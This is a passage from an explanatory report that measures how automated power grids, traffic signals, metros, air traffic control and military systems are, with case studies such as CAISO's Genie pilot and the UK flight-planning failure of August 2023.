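The best figures on automatic dispatch are for batteries in early 2024, after the operator relaunched the platform. Modo Energy, a research firm, found that batteries received an average of 260 new instructions a day in the week before the relaunch and 540 a day in the week beginning 8 January. Their dispatched volume rose only slightly. Energy-Storage.news' *Great Britain’s battery fleet dispatching 47% more energy* later reported, from the operator's data, that about half of the battery volume dispatched went through the new platform. Batteries made only some of the corrections, so this was a far smaller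 share of Britain's electricity. Modo Energy noted that the platform didn't at that time handle actions the operator took because of network limits.

#### Skip rates

There is less evidence on how often engineers override the software. The closest published figure is the skip rate, the percentage of required energy for which NESO passed over a cheaper available unit. If NESO needs 5 MWh and skips 2 MWh of cheaper energy, the rate is 40%.

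The figure depends on how it is calculated. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Project updates* (2025) revised the rates for bids twice, first to fix a bug and then to exclude units that were providing a frequency service or that NESO had positioned to provide one.

| Skip rate for bids | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As first calculated | 53% | 45% |
| After the bug fix | 49% | 42% |
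| After excluding frequency services | 47% | 40% |

The last method gave monthly rates of 36% to 47% for bids and 30% to 40% for offers from January to September 2025.

Reading these rates as override rates would overstate human intervention, because a skip can have many causes. NESO's staff had listed 38 possible causes by November 2025. One long-standing difficulty is that the control room could rely on a battery's declared energy for only the next 30 minutes. This made a cheap battery that might run out harder to use than a gas plant, for engineers and programs alike. National Grid ESO had earlier reported that it could assign a reason to more than 99% of its actions in every month. But a reason such as a network limit doesn't show whether an engineer or a program made the choice. Measuring the true override rate would require comparing the program's recommendations with the instructions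 that engineers sent.

Two later reports seem to conflict, but both could be right. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) attributes falling skip rates to changes in the control room and the grid's technical rules. Modo Energy found that battery dispatch rates fell in summer 2026 because batteries offered more than twice as much energy as a year earlier, while NESO accepted almost the same amount. If batteries offer 200 MWh instead of 100 and NESO still buys 40, the accepted share falls from 40% to 20%. The skip rate can also fall if most of the additional offers are too expensive to be worth accepting.

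Dispatch has become more automatic but still needs staff. NESO's plans for 2025 included additional dispatch engineers and a battery specialist on duty around the clock. Outsiders depend on the operator's own records to judge these engineers' work. In an August presentation, *Operational Transparency Forum* (2026), NESO announced an independent investigation into whistleblowers' allegations about its operational decisions and record-keeping. The allegations were unproven at that point.

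### What share of grid control is automated

By number of actions, the control of power stations and grids is close to 100% automatic. Relays, governors and automatic generation control (AGC) act constantly, and nobody approves their individual actions. The first section's invented power station, with 900 automatic corrections for each hourly decision, fairly illustrates this count.

The automated share of a grid can come out as almost any figure, depending on which energy is counted. In NERC's Texas example, the whole immediate response was automatic, but it amounted to 759 MW, about 1.2% of the 61,900 MW customers were using. Most of the rest followed from schedules and dispatch instructions, which programs calculate from prices and limits that people set.

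Suppose a grid delivers 60,000 MWh in an hour, of which 59,000 were scheduled the day before, 900 came from changes made through economic dispatch, and 100 came from corrections by governors and automatic generation control (AGC). If only the corrections count as automated, the automated share of the energy is 0.2%. Including economic dispatch raises it to 1.7%. If the day-ahead schedule also counts, because an optimisation program produced it, the share is 100%.

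An engineer who says that people run the grid probably means that they set its schedule and limits and make the decisions in an emergency, while someone who calls it almost entirely automatic may mean the second-to-second control of its frequency. The table shows which of these tasks each layer involves.

| Layer | Typical timescale | Type of algorithm | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | fractions of a second | mostly fixed rules | choose the settings, investigate and restore service |
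| Reactor shutdown | seconds or less | fixed limits, agreement between sensors | set the limits, can also trigger a shutdown, decide on restart |
| Governors and inverter controls | milliseconds to seconds | feedback control with a droop rule | choose droop and deadband, check performance later |
| Automatic generation control | commands every 2–6 seconds, effect over minutes | feedback control using the area control error | watch, and keep enough plants available |
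| Economic dispatch | about every 5 minutes | optimisation | set prices and limits, can change the result |
| Britain's bulk dispatch | minutes | optimisation, or a list in price order | set or accept a target, sometimes choose the units |
| Battery trading | seconds to hours | fixed rules, optimisation or machine learning | set limits, watch, can stop all trading |
| Day-ahead scheduling | hours to a day | optimisation with forecasts | submit bids, question forecasts, add or remove plants |

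## Machine learning and language models in grid operation

Most of the grid's automatic controls follow fixed rules or use optimisation. Machine learning usually has a less direct role, such as producing forecasts that people or other programs use. More recently, grid companies have begun trying language models, mainly on paperwork and alarms. Errors are more dangerous in systems that more directly control physical actions, such as opening a switch or changing a power station's output.

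### Forecasts and inspections

Santee Cooper, a publicly owned utility in South Carolina, announced in September 2026 that it would use a Google weather model to improve its electricity demand forecasts. The model gives probabilities for the weather up to 15 days ahead. According to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, Google is also helping build a forecasting model that accounts for two lakes large enough to affect the local weather. The utility's finance chief said that a one-degree error can mean a difference of about 100 MW in demand, and that emergency power to cover it could cost up to $1,000 per MWh, or $100,000 an hour. She expects to save millions of dollars a year, but this is a projection from an announcement made with Google, not a reported result.

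A forecast affects the grid only through the decisions based on it. If a demand forecast is 100 MW too low, staff may approve a schedule that leaves a needed plant switched off.

Inspection tools also provide information that people must act on. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data on vegetation, and Con Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI to look for equipment problems before they affect customers. A crew wastes a visit if such a tool wrongly flags a tree, and a tree it misses keeps growing towards the line until someone notices. Stewart and colleagues describe VoltWrite, a private language-model system that Dairyland Power Cooperative developed and offers to other rural cooperatives. Field inspectors can use it through augmented-reality glasses.

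### Outage requests in California

Owners of power stations and lines need to coordinate maintenance with the grid operator. Two lines might each be safe to switch off alone, but switching off both on the same day could overload a third. Staff at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, therefore check every maintenance request.

*Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes CAISO's pilot of Genie, a tool from the software company OATI. Genie receives maintenance requests, past records, operating procedures and public price data. A language model and several agents look for anomalies, identify the affected parts of the grid and recommend next steps, but operators make the final decisions. An engineer can ask which requests might limit a transmission path tomorrow, and the tool answers with references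 to the documents it used.

That account includes data up to July 2025. By July 2026, the tool was in daily use, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's account of a panel at that month's meeting of the IEEE Power & Energy Society, a professional body for power engineers. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, the vendor, which convened the panel. The vendor is therefore reporting the results, although Khuhro attributes them to a presentation by CAISO's Gopinathan.

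CAISO also oversees reliability for much of the western United States, and in that role it receives more than 500 new requests for generation outages and 200 for transmission outages a day. Khuhro reports that reviewing a day's outages takes about 40 staff hours. Every night, one of Genie's agents analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. Other agents answer questions about procedures and monitor important outages for new problems.

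The eight minutes cover only the first pass, since people still review the requests. Khuhro doesn't report how many of the 40 hours the tool saves or how many problems it misses. When an audience member asked about missed events, the panel recommended comparing the tools with classical methods and keeping people involved, but gave no measured error rate.

### An alarm assistant and a control-room prototype

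A storm can set off 1,000 alarms an hour in a control room, according to Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*. His employer, the National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, or NREL), is developing an assistant called SEA-IT to help operators interpret them.

SEA-IT takes in alarms and operating instructions and uses a language model to explain what may be happening. In Kroposki's example, several substations have stopped sending measurements, lines are overloading and the frequency is falling. The operator answers yes or no to prompts to restart the communications link, recalculate the power flow and redispatch generation. SEA-IT also warns of a possible energy emergency and finds the relevant NERC procedure.

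The laboratory's broader prototype, eGridGPT, combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulation of the grid that engineers can use to test a recommendation before acting on it. SEA-IT runs on local computers (Choi 2026, *Control Room of the Future*). One reason, according to Kroposki's slides, is that NERC's security rules don't currently allow cloud services. But Khuhro reports that researchers have demonstrated ways to build compliant cloud applications for control rooms.

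An assistant that cannot act itself can still cause a wrong action. If it left out one alarm in 500 during a storm, at Kroposki's figure of 1,000 alarms an hour, two an hour would be missing from the summary, and an operator with time to read only the summary wouldn't know. That figure does not measure how accurately SEA-IT summarizes alarms.

### Other results from the July 2026 meeting

Khuhro's article presents "three deployments" but describes only CAISO's as being in daily use. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) presented a design for agents that help operators, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) presented its plans for future control rooms and a joint project to test tools.

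PNNL's Alex Anderson reported that language models invent types of data that don't exist and sometimes ignore instructions, for example by writing a database query in the wrong language. His design gives agents grid data in a standard format and has them call conventional programs for the physics calculations. An agent would look for overloaded lines, find other routes for the power, check the generators' limits and propose a change. It would then run a contingency analysis, which simulates the failure of important equipment to see whether the rest of the grid could keep operating. But if the data are out of date, the agent may recommend something dangerous, and a simulation that uses the same data may fail to show the danger.

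### Systems that act without approval

People make the final decision in all of the operational tools below.

| System | Most direct output | Status | Who described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santee Cooper's weather and demand models | forecasts | planned in September 2026 | utility and vendor |
| New York Power Authority's drone analysis | vegetation to inspect or cut | used, extent unclear | regulator |
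| CAISO's Genie | recommendations on outage requests | pilot in 2025, daily use by July 2026 | CAISO for the pilot, vendor for daily use |
| SEA-IT and eGridGPT | recommended control actions | prototypes | the laboratory |
| PNNL's agents | recommendations tested by simulation | design | vendor, from PNNL's talk |

None of these accounts documents a grid where a learned system opens switches or changes a power station's output without approval. Stewart and colleagues write that grid operators already use AI to "isolate faults", which could mean opening switches or merely locating the damage. The sentence doesn't name a grid, and it cites a web article from Plexigrid, a software company. Santee Cooper plans to use AI agents to "execute multi-step processes autonomously" but declined to say which processes. OATI's "autonomous agents" can start work when something happens on the grid, but Khuhro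 describes their work as analysis, monitoring and advice.

Learned systems may already affect physical output indirectly, through the owners of power stations and batteries. A battery's trading program can use a learned price forecast to buy and sell without anyone's approval, and the battery then charges or discharges to match. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reports that US power generators use AI for both bidding and plant operations, but it doesn't establish how often anyone approves the results. The companies remain responsible for AI-directed trades under federal guidance summarised in Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026).

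Software can also adjust demand. Utility Dive describes Emerald AI, a company whose platform turns a utility's request for lower demand into targets for a data centre's computing, cooling and batteries. The utility and the data centre agree on the limits in advance, so people may not need to approve each adjustment. The company says it doesn't directly control either side's operations, and its description doesn't specify how much of the platform relies on machine learning.

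### New York's inventory of AI use

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their use of AI. The commission had gathered examples but hadn't yet counted AI uses, and it concluded that it was still unclear how widely the state's utilities used AI. The order, which Utility Dive called an audit, requires a complete inventory of AI uses, along with each utility's policies and procedures. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), utilities had 60 days to file their first reports, which puts the deadline in mid-November, and must then report twice a year.

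Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Utility Dive, 2026) quotes passages of the regulators' order. These suggest that the "growing dependency" in the headline refers to utilities' increasing use of AI in day-to-day operations, which exposes them to AI errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". A member of the regulator's staff called the possible failure of these systems "a new risk category".

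Like surveys of AI use, an inventory doesn't measure dependence, meaning the capacity lost when a system stops. A utility that could manage well without any of its 40 listed uses of AI would be less dependent on AI than one that couldn't restore power after a storm without its only listed system.

The commission's definition of AI may also make the inventories hard to compare. It covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by people. Economic dispatch arguably fits it, so one utility might list decades-old optimisation software that another leaves out. The commission plans to look at the types of AI in use, which would help separate machine learning from language models.

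Regulators in other states know little more. Mondaq reports that no state regulator had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations as of August 2026, and only Arizona had opened a formal examination. In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned for a similar review, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). They asked about the level of human oversight and about outside vendors. Vendors matter because, as Stewart and colleagues note, smaller utilities often buy products with AI already built in.

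### Obstacles to closed-loop control

In closed-loop use, a learned system would keep adjusting the grid without waiting for approval. This could help most in the emergencies that offer the fewest examples to learn from. If a type of failure happens once every ten years on average, there is about a 61% chance that five years of records contain no example of it. According to Choi, confidentiality agreements also keep much grid data out of training sets.

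Kroposki gives 57 GW as the typical winter peak in demand in Texas and 67 GW as the extreme one, but demand peaked at 69 GW during the storm of February 2021. A forecasting model built from decision trees, like the one used to estimate HFT, can't predict a peak higher than any in its training data. Engineers can add simulated emergencies to that data, but the simulator may leave out the failures that occur in the next real one.

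A learned model's output can also violate physical limits. In the earlier dispatch example, the line from plant A could carry only 300 MW, so the optimiser took 300 MW from A and 200 MW from B. A model trained on thousands of past solutions might give 304 and 196, which meets demand but overloads the line. A separate program can catch and correct this error, but on a real grid, changing one plant's output alters the flow on many lines, so the program has to recalculate them all before accepting the correction.

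Certification is difficult partly because of the amount of testing required. An engineer can read a relay's rule and check that it trips at 2,000 amperes. A large neural network has no such rule to read, so the evidence has to come mostly from trials. If a system makes no dangerous errors in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is roughly

$$p_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that it fails in fewer than one emergency in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 emergencies without a dangerous error. No control room has that many emergencies, so most would have to be simulated.

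Each retraining may also change the system's behaviour and make some earlier tests irrelevant. Mondaq points out that frequent updates could make it hard to comply with NERC's rules on managing changes to software. The July panel recommended using operators' feedback to plan improvements instead of letting a model retrain itself on the live grid. NERC certifies human operators, and Choi asks whether an AI system would have to meet the same standard.

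### The case for faster automation

Grids are becoming harder to run by hand. *For the electric grid watchdog, the AI era is about moving fast* (Skibell, 2026) reports that the head of NERC expects North America to need another 200 GW of electricity over the next five to seven years, largely because of data centres. Utility Dive cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that US data centres' demand will rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027. Stewart and colleagues point out that this demand depends on what the computers are doing and can change regardless of the weather or the time of day, which makes conventional forecasts less useful.

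Wind farms, solar farms and batteries connect through inverters and usually don't add the inertia of a heavy spinning generator. With less inertia, the frequency falls faster after a failure. Before any controls respond, its initial rate of change is

$$\frac{df}{dt}=-\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

where *f*<sub>0</sub> is the normal frequency, Δ*P* the lost generation and *E* the energy stored in the spinning machines. Suppose a 60 Hz grid loses 1,000 MW while its machines store 100,000 megawatt-seconds. The frequency starts to fall by 0.3 Hz a second. With half the stored energy, it falls by 0.6 Hz a second and would be half a hertz low in less than a second.

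This is a strong argument for automation but a weak one for machine learning. A person could not respond in time, but an inverter with a fixed droop rule can, and engineers can test that rule in advance. The case for machine learning is stronger when the problem is difficult because there are so many possible choices. A future operator might have to coordinate 10,000 batteries, many with different owners and charge levels, while demand from data centres changes from minute to minute. A learned model could quickly propose good settings for the batteries, and a conventional program could check them against the grid's limits.

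Kroposki's plans for future control rooms include more automation "especially in emergency condition", because that is when operators most need help. Stewart and colleagues suggest matching the safeguards to the consequences of an error. A program that writes customers' energy reports can work with little supervision, while high-consequence actions such as autonomous protection may need a conventional backup system and a way for people to take over.

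A grid company could also start by letting a learned system act only within a small range, such as changing each battery's output by up to 5 MW. It would need to cap the total change across all batteries too. If a faulty forecast made the system shift the output of 200 batteries by 5 MW in the same direction, the total change would be 1,000 MW, as much as losing a large nuclear reactor.

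## Automation of road, rail and air traffic

Almost all traffic lights change automatically, but most metro trains still have a driver and air traffic controllers tell pilots where to fly. Traffic can depend heavily on software even where people make the decisions. In August 2023 a program that only prepares information for British air traffic controllers stopped working, and the controllers had to restrict flights for seven hours.

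### Fixed-time, actuated and adaptive signals

A fixed-time signal repeats a plan prepared by an engineer, such as 40 seconds of green for the main road and 30 for the side road, regardless of traffic. This is open-loop control, like a boiler on a timer. The controller may store several plans and switch between them at set times, so that the morning rush has different timings from the night.

A vehicle-actuated signal responds to traffic sensed by detectors, often loops of wire under the road that sense a car's metal. Suppose a side road gets at least 7 seconds of green, each car that crosses the detector keeps the light green for another 3 seconds, and the green can last at most 30 seconds. A single car then gets 7 seconds, and a steady stream gets the full 30. A semi-actuated junction typically has detectors only on the side road, and the main road stays green until a vehicle arrives on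 the side road.

An adaptive traffic signal system calculates new timings from detector data, often for a whole group of junctions. One of the best known is SCOOT, which dates from 1979 and is widely used in Britain, according to Hull City Council's *Split Cycle Offset Optimisation Technique (SCOOT)*. It adjusts the split (how the green time is divided), the cycle (how long one full round of the lights takes) and the offset (the delay between greens at neighbouring junctions). Its detectors are usually well before the junction, so the program can estimate a queue before the cars reach it.

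To choose the split, such a program can compare how full each green period is:

$$x=\frac{q}{s\,g}$$

Here *q* is the number of vehicles arriving per cycle, *g* the seconds of green and *s* the number of vehicles that can leave per second of green. Suppose the cycle lasts 80 seconds, changing the lights takes 10 of those seconds, and one vehicle can leave every two seconds of green. In each cycle 18 vehicles arrive on the main road and 9 on the side road.

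| Main road green | Side road green | Main road, how full | Side road, how full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 30 s | 90% | 60% |
| 44 s | 26 s | 82% | 69% |
| 47 s | 23 s | 77% | 78% |

The program shifts green time from the emptier road to the fuller one, a few seconds at a time, until the two are about equally full. The small steps keep one faulty reading from disrupting traffic. The offset, which is the delay between the start of green at one junction and at the next, depends on the distance between them and the speed of the cars. If the next junction is 400 metres away and cars travel at 10 metres a second, its green should start about 40 seconds later.

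People decide what a traffic-light program may change. According to *General Principles of Traffic Control by Light Signals* (2006), an advisory leaflet, amber always lasts three seconds in Britain, and only the length of the green depends on the method of control. An adaptive system therefore can't shorten the amber to let more cars through.

None of these methods needs machine learning, but a learned model can use past traffic data to look for better timings. Google's Green Light works roughly this way. City engineers decide whether to adopt its suggestions, but nobody approves each of the 1,080 cycles a day that a signal with an 80-second cycle then runs. In London, the transport authority TfL has a new platform that allows an optimiser called FUSION to replace SCOOT after more than 30 years. TfL describes FUSION as "intelligent", but that doesn't establish whether it learns from data.

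### How many signals respond to traffic

Japan's Fukushima Prefectural Police publish an unusually clear count in *交通安全施設と交通規制* (roughly, "Traffic safety facilities and traffic regulation"). The figures below are for March 2025.

| Type of signal | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | 2,430 | 61% |
| Push-button | 742 | 19% |
| Semi-actuated | 728 | 18% |
| Fully actuated | 0 | 0% |
| Single-light and tunnel signals | 98 | 2% |
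| Total | 3,998 | 100% |

Practically all 3,998 traffic signals are automated, if "automated" means that nobody approves each change. Only 18% have detectors that respond to vehicles, and 37% respond to either vehicles or a pedestrian's button. The table has no row for adaptive control, so it doesn't show whether a central computer adjusts some of the fixed cycles.

British figures also depend on the definition. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport* reproduces a government answer that most UK signals are "already traffic responsive". The question was about lights that sense traffic, so the answer presumably includes ordinary actuated signals. Adaptive control is less common. *England facing traffic light repairs backlog of over £80m* (Browne, 2022) reports that about a third of 83 English local authorities surveyed had few or no junctions under SCOOT or MOVA, another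 adaptive system. The survey counted authorities rather than junctions, so it doesn't show what share of England's signals are adaptive.

England has about 29,500 traffic signal controllers, judging by ITS UK's *'Stuck on Red' campaign launched to tackle decline in traffic tech*. The industry group calls 15,000 of them, just over half, obsolete, though its members would benefit if they were replaced. An obsolete controller running a fixed plan still automates the lights as fully as a new one.

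The United States has many more signals but no single operator to count them. *Arterial Management Program*, an older Federal Highway Administration page, estimates 311,000 signals under more than 3,000 state and local agencies, or about 100 each. *Intelligent Transportation Systems for Traffic Signal Control*, an older government brochure, gives more than 330,000.

Among agencies with traffic signals in a 2023 U.S. government survey, 98% of state transport department districts and 94% of local agencies had detectors at junctions, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* (2025). Only 36% of the districts and 21% of the local agencies had any adaptive signals, and many of those had few.

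| Junctions with adaptive control | State districts that use it | Local agencies that use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 24% | 86% | 55% |
| 25% to 99% | 12% | 34% |
| 100% | 2% | 11% |

These bands allow a rough estimate of the average adaptive share per agency. If every state district were at the top of its band, the average for all districts with signals would be

$$0.36\times(0.86\times24\%+0.12\times99\%+0.02\times100\%)\approx12\%$$

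The share would be about 2% at the bottom of the bands. The same calculation gives 4% to 12% for local agencies. Each agency counts equally, whether it has ten signals or 1,000, so the share of all US signals could be outside these ranges. The local figures are also less certain, because only 47% of local agencies responded to the *Intelligent Transportation Systems Deployment Tracking Survey*, compared with 78% of state districts (Aaron, Lynch and colleagues, 2024).

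Driverless taxis automate the driving of individual vehicles, not the management of traffic, and they follow the same signals as other cars. The most useful measure of their share of traffic is distance. If all the vehicles in a city cover 20 million kilometres a day and 1,000 driverless taxis cover 200 each, the taxis' share is 1%. If they drive a quarter of that distance without passengers, they provide less travel than the 1% suggests. Their share of taxi rides would be much higher, because that measure leaves out private cars, buses and lorries.

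### Grades of train automation

The rail industry rates the automation of driving on a scale of grades, from GoA0 to GoA4.

| Grade | Who drives | What people on board do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | a driver, by sight | everything |
| GoA1 | a driver, with automatic braking as a safeguard | drive, stop at stations, work the doors |
| GoA2 | a computer between stations | start the train, usually work the doors, take over if something goes wrong |
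| GoA3 | a computer | an attendant helps passengers and deals with emergencies |
| GoA4 | a computer | no staff needed |

Even at GoA4, people plan the timetable and watch the line from a control room. At every grade above GoA0, preventing collisions depends largely on a signalling system that follows fixed rules. If one train occupies a section of track, the system does not clear another to enter it, whether or not the second train has a driver.

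The latest worldwide count, in *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), covers only unattended operation (GoA4). The unattended share depends on the unit of measurement.

| Unit | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with at least one unattended line, among cities with a metro | 21% | 30% |
| Lines | 9% | 14% |
| Kilometres | 6% | 11% |
| Cars | 4% | 9% |

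At the end of 2023, unattended lines covered 2,279 of the world's 20,453 km of metro, or about 11%. The share of cities is almost three times the share of kilometres because a city counts even if it has only one short unattended line. These figures don't measure the share of metro travel in which a computer drives. UITP's count excludes GoA2 lines, where a computer does most of the driving, because they have a driver on board.

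Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* gives a lower count, attributed to UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger, of 1,686 km of unattended lines in 2023, or 9% of the world's metros. The counts may differ partly because of the date of the data. If 1,686 km was 9% of the total, rounded to the nearest percent, the total was between about 17,700 and 19,800 km, which fits UITP's world totals for 2021 and 2022 but not 2023.

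Unattended metro lines have spread quickly, though more slowly than planned. They covered 1,026 km in December 2018, and UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) forecast that this length would triple by 2023 if projects kept to schedule. By 2023 it had grown to about 2.2 times the 2018 length. According to Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros*, Riyadh has since opened a 176 km driverless network, which alone would add almost 8% to the 2023 length.

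### Autopilots and air traffic control

An airliner's autopilot can hold a height and direction or follow a route that the pilots have entered. The pilots choose what it should do, watch it and can switch it off, so they are on the loop. A separate collision-avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft. If two come dangerously close, it selects which should climb and which should descend and instructs the crews, who normally comply.

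Controllers on the ground try to keep aircraft a safe distance apart. Machines gather and analyse most of the information and fly the aircraft, but a person chooses the action. For example, if two airliners are at the same height on paths that will cross in eight minutes, software combines radar and flight plans, predicts the conflict and warns the controller. The controller decides which aircraft should move and gives its pilot a clearance, such as permission to descend 1,000 feet. The pilot then enters the new height into the autopilot.

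The automated share in this example is zero if measured by clearances, because the controller gives all of them. But the controller could not handle as many aircraft without the software, which needs data on where each flight is going to predict conflicts.

### The UK flight-planning failure of August 2023

Airlines send each flight plan to Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. Eurocontrol converts the plan to a standard format, adds waypoints (named points along the route) and passes it to the countries the aircraft will cross. NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, then uses a program called FPRSA-R to find the British part of the route for its controllers.

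At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday, FPRSA-R received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the UK's aviation regulator, explains what happened next:

1. The program found the waypoint where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and began looking for the exit.
2. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them and they weren't in the airline's original plan.
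3. The third candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
4. The program accepted DVL as the exit, which meant that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before it arrived there.
5. Because this was impossible, the program shut itself off from the controllers' system to avoid sending them wrong data.

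The backup then took over, received the same plan and also stopped. It had its own power supply and data feed and was in a different room, but it ran identical software. Both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds.

The airline's flight plan was valid. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another waypoint, and NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicates. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that part of the logic when it wrote the program. The program had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without encountering this combination of waypoints.

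Restarting the program didn't help, because the same plan was still first in the queue and stopped it again. NATS called the supplier after four hours, and within about 30 minutes the supplier's engineers found how to isolate the plan. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, according to NATS's own investigation report.

#### Dependence on the program

FPRSA-R typically handled 800 plans an hour in a busy period, and staff could enter about 60 by hand. The dependence formula from the first section gives

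$$D=1-\frac{60}{800}=0.925$$

The result is 0.93 at the peak rate of 900 plans and 0.91 at 700, the low end of the CAA's busy range. Staff had seven terminals for entering plans. If they used all seven, each terminal handled one plan about every seven minutes.

The immediate effect was much smaller than the formula suggests, because the controllers' system held four hours of flight data. Those data became less accurate as flights changed their routes and times, and staff had to use much of their limited capacity to update the data for aircraft already in the air. NATS therefore restricted traffic in steps.

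| From | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 |
| 12:30 | 60 |
| 13:00 | 30 |
| 15:24 | limits gradually eased |
| 18:03 | no limits |

NATS put the first limit at about 75% of expected demand, which implies demand of about 480 flights an hour. The lowest limit was 6% of that demand. Actual traffic fell less because the limits didn't apply to aircraft already flying or coming from outside Europe and its neighbouring regions. Over the day, about 75% of planned flights operated.

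The disruption lasted much longer than the fault. The CAA estimates that it affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, often for several days, and the review puts the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. Disruption also outlasted the repair in December 2014, when controllers got their computer system back at 15:49 but didn't lift the last restriction until 20:30, according to *NATS system failure 12 12 14 independent enquiry final report*.

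NATS estimates that about 200 more staff, on duty around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, could do 80% of FPRSA-R's work by hand. That would lower NATS's dependence on the program to about 0.2 and cost £10.75 million a year. NATS also expects that so much manual entry would cause more errors. The review panel agreed that the cost and the safety risk were too high, and asked NATS to look for other ways to keep more flights moving. The CAA's *Final Status Update* has since confirmed that all of the review's recommendations have led to action.

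## Autonomy in military systems

Some warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile by themselves, while most attack drones in Ukraine still need a pilot. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on which steps of an attack the machine performs and on whose definition is used. Published figures rarely show how many weapons are autonomous, because they mostly count other things, such as drones of every kind or software projects.

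### The steps of an attack

Armed forces call an attack an engagement, and the steps that lead to it the kill chain. In a simple version, people or machines detect an object, identify it, choose it as a target, approve the attack, guide the weapon and assess the damage.

| Step | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Radar-seeking loitering munition | Drone with automatic terminal guidance | Software that proposes targets |
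|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | machine | machine | person, through a camera | machine |
| Identifying | machine | machine | person, sometimes with software | both |
| Choosing the target | machine | machine | person | machine proposes, person chooses |
| Approving | crew, in advance | commander, in advance | person | person |
| Guiding | machine | machine | person, then machine | depends on the weapon |
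| Assessing | machine, then crew | person, from other sources | person, often with a second drone | both |

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, then destroys itself on impact. The columns show common arrangements, and a crew can often change whether a person or the system performs a step by switching modes. Logistics and planning tools have no column because they support attacks without carrying out any of the six steps.

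### Ship and missile defences

Ships need automatic defences because missiles leave crews little time to react. A missile that comes over the horizon 24 km from a ship, flying at 300 metres a second, will arrive in 80 seconds. If the crew takes 50 seconds to decide that it is hostile, the missile will by then be 9 km away. A short-range gun that can hit it only in the last 1,500 metres has five seconds to do so.

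In automatic mode, the gun's radar measures the speed, height and direction of each object, and a computer compares the measurements with fixed rules. An object flying fast towards the ship meets them. The computer then aims, fires, checks whether the object is still coming and fires again if necessary, and no step in the process requires machine learning.

The crew decide when to switch the mode on and in which directions the gun may fire, and they can stop it, which puts them "on the loop". But five seconds is barely enough to notice a mistake. Crews of land-based missile defences may have a little longer and still make mistakes, as in 2003, when US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

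### Loitering munitions and drones

The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s, detects enemy radars by their signals and attacks them. No person approves each target, so Just Security describes the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A commander decides where and when to launch it, which limits the radars it can find. A machine can recognize a radar signal much more easily than it can tell a tank from a tractor, which is one reason such weapons could be built decades before modern AI.

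Most small attack drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, and jamming can cut the link just before impact. With automatic terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the video feed, and software follows it in the image and steers the drone towards it. If the link fails when the drone is 400 metres away and flying at 20 metres a second, the drone needs another 20 seconds to reach that point. A vehicle moving at 10 metres a second travels 200 metres in that time, so the drone would probably miss without the software.

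In this example, the pilot chooses the target and approves the attack, so the machine only handles guidance. But the pilot can't call off the attack during those 20 seconds, even if a bus pulls up beside the vehicle.

Operators controlled early versions of the American Switchblade 600 drone until the final dive, when software took over. Software did more in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators still selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path after losing the radio signal, use its camera to identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact.

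It can be hard to establish afterwards what a weapon did by itself. A 2021 UN report described how the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, was used in Libya to attack convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out precision strikes with the Kargu-2. Without a data connection, the drone could have been choosing its own targets or flying towards one that somebody had chosen before the connection failed.

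### Software that proposes targets

Other military software combines reports from many sensors, shows the result on a map and may suggest what to attack. Ukraine's Delta system began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Delta now takes in data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot. It also keeps Ukrainian drones out of each other's way and uses AI to analyse live video.

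The closest US equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which was built for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a program of record, which normally gives a system a lasting place in the budget. CSIS calls it "real software people actually use", but the Army, Navy and Air Force are each also building their own systems. Even an exact count of Maven users would be a poor measure of automation, because an officer who only reads the map would count the same as one who approves strikes on targets the software suggested.

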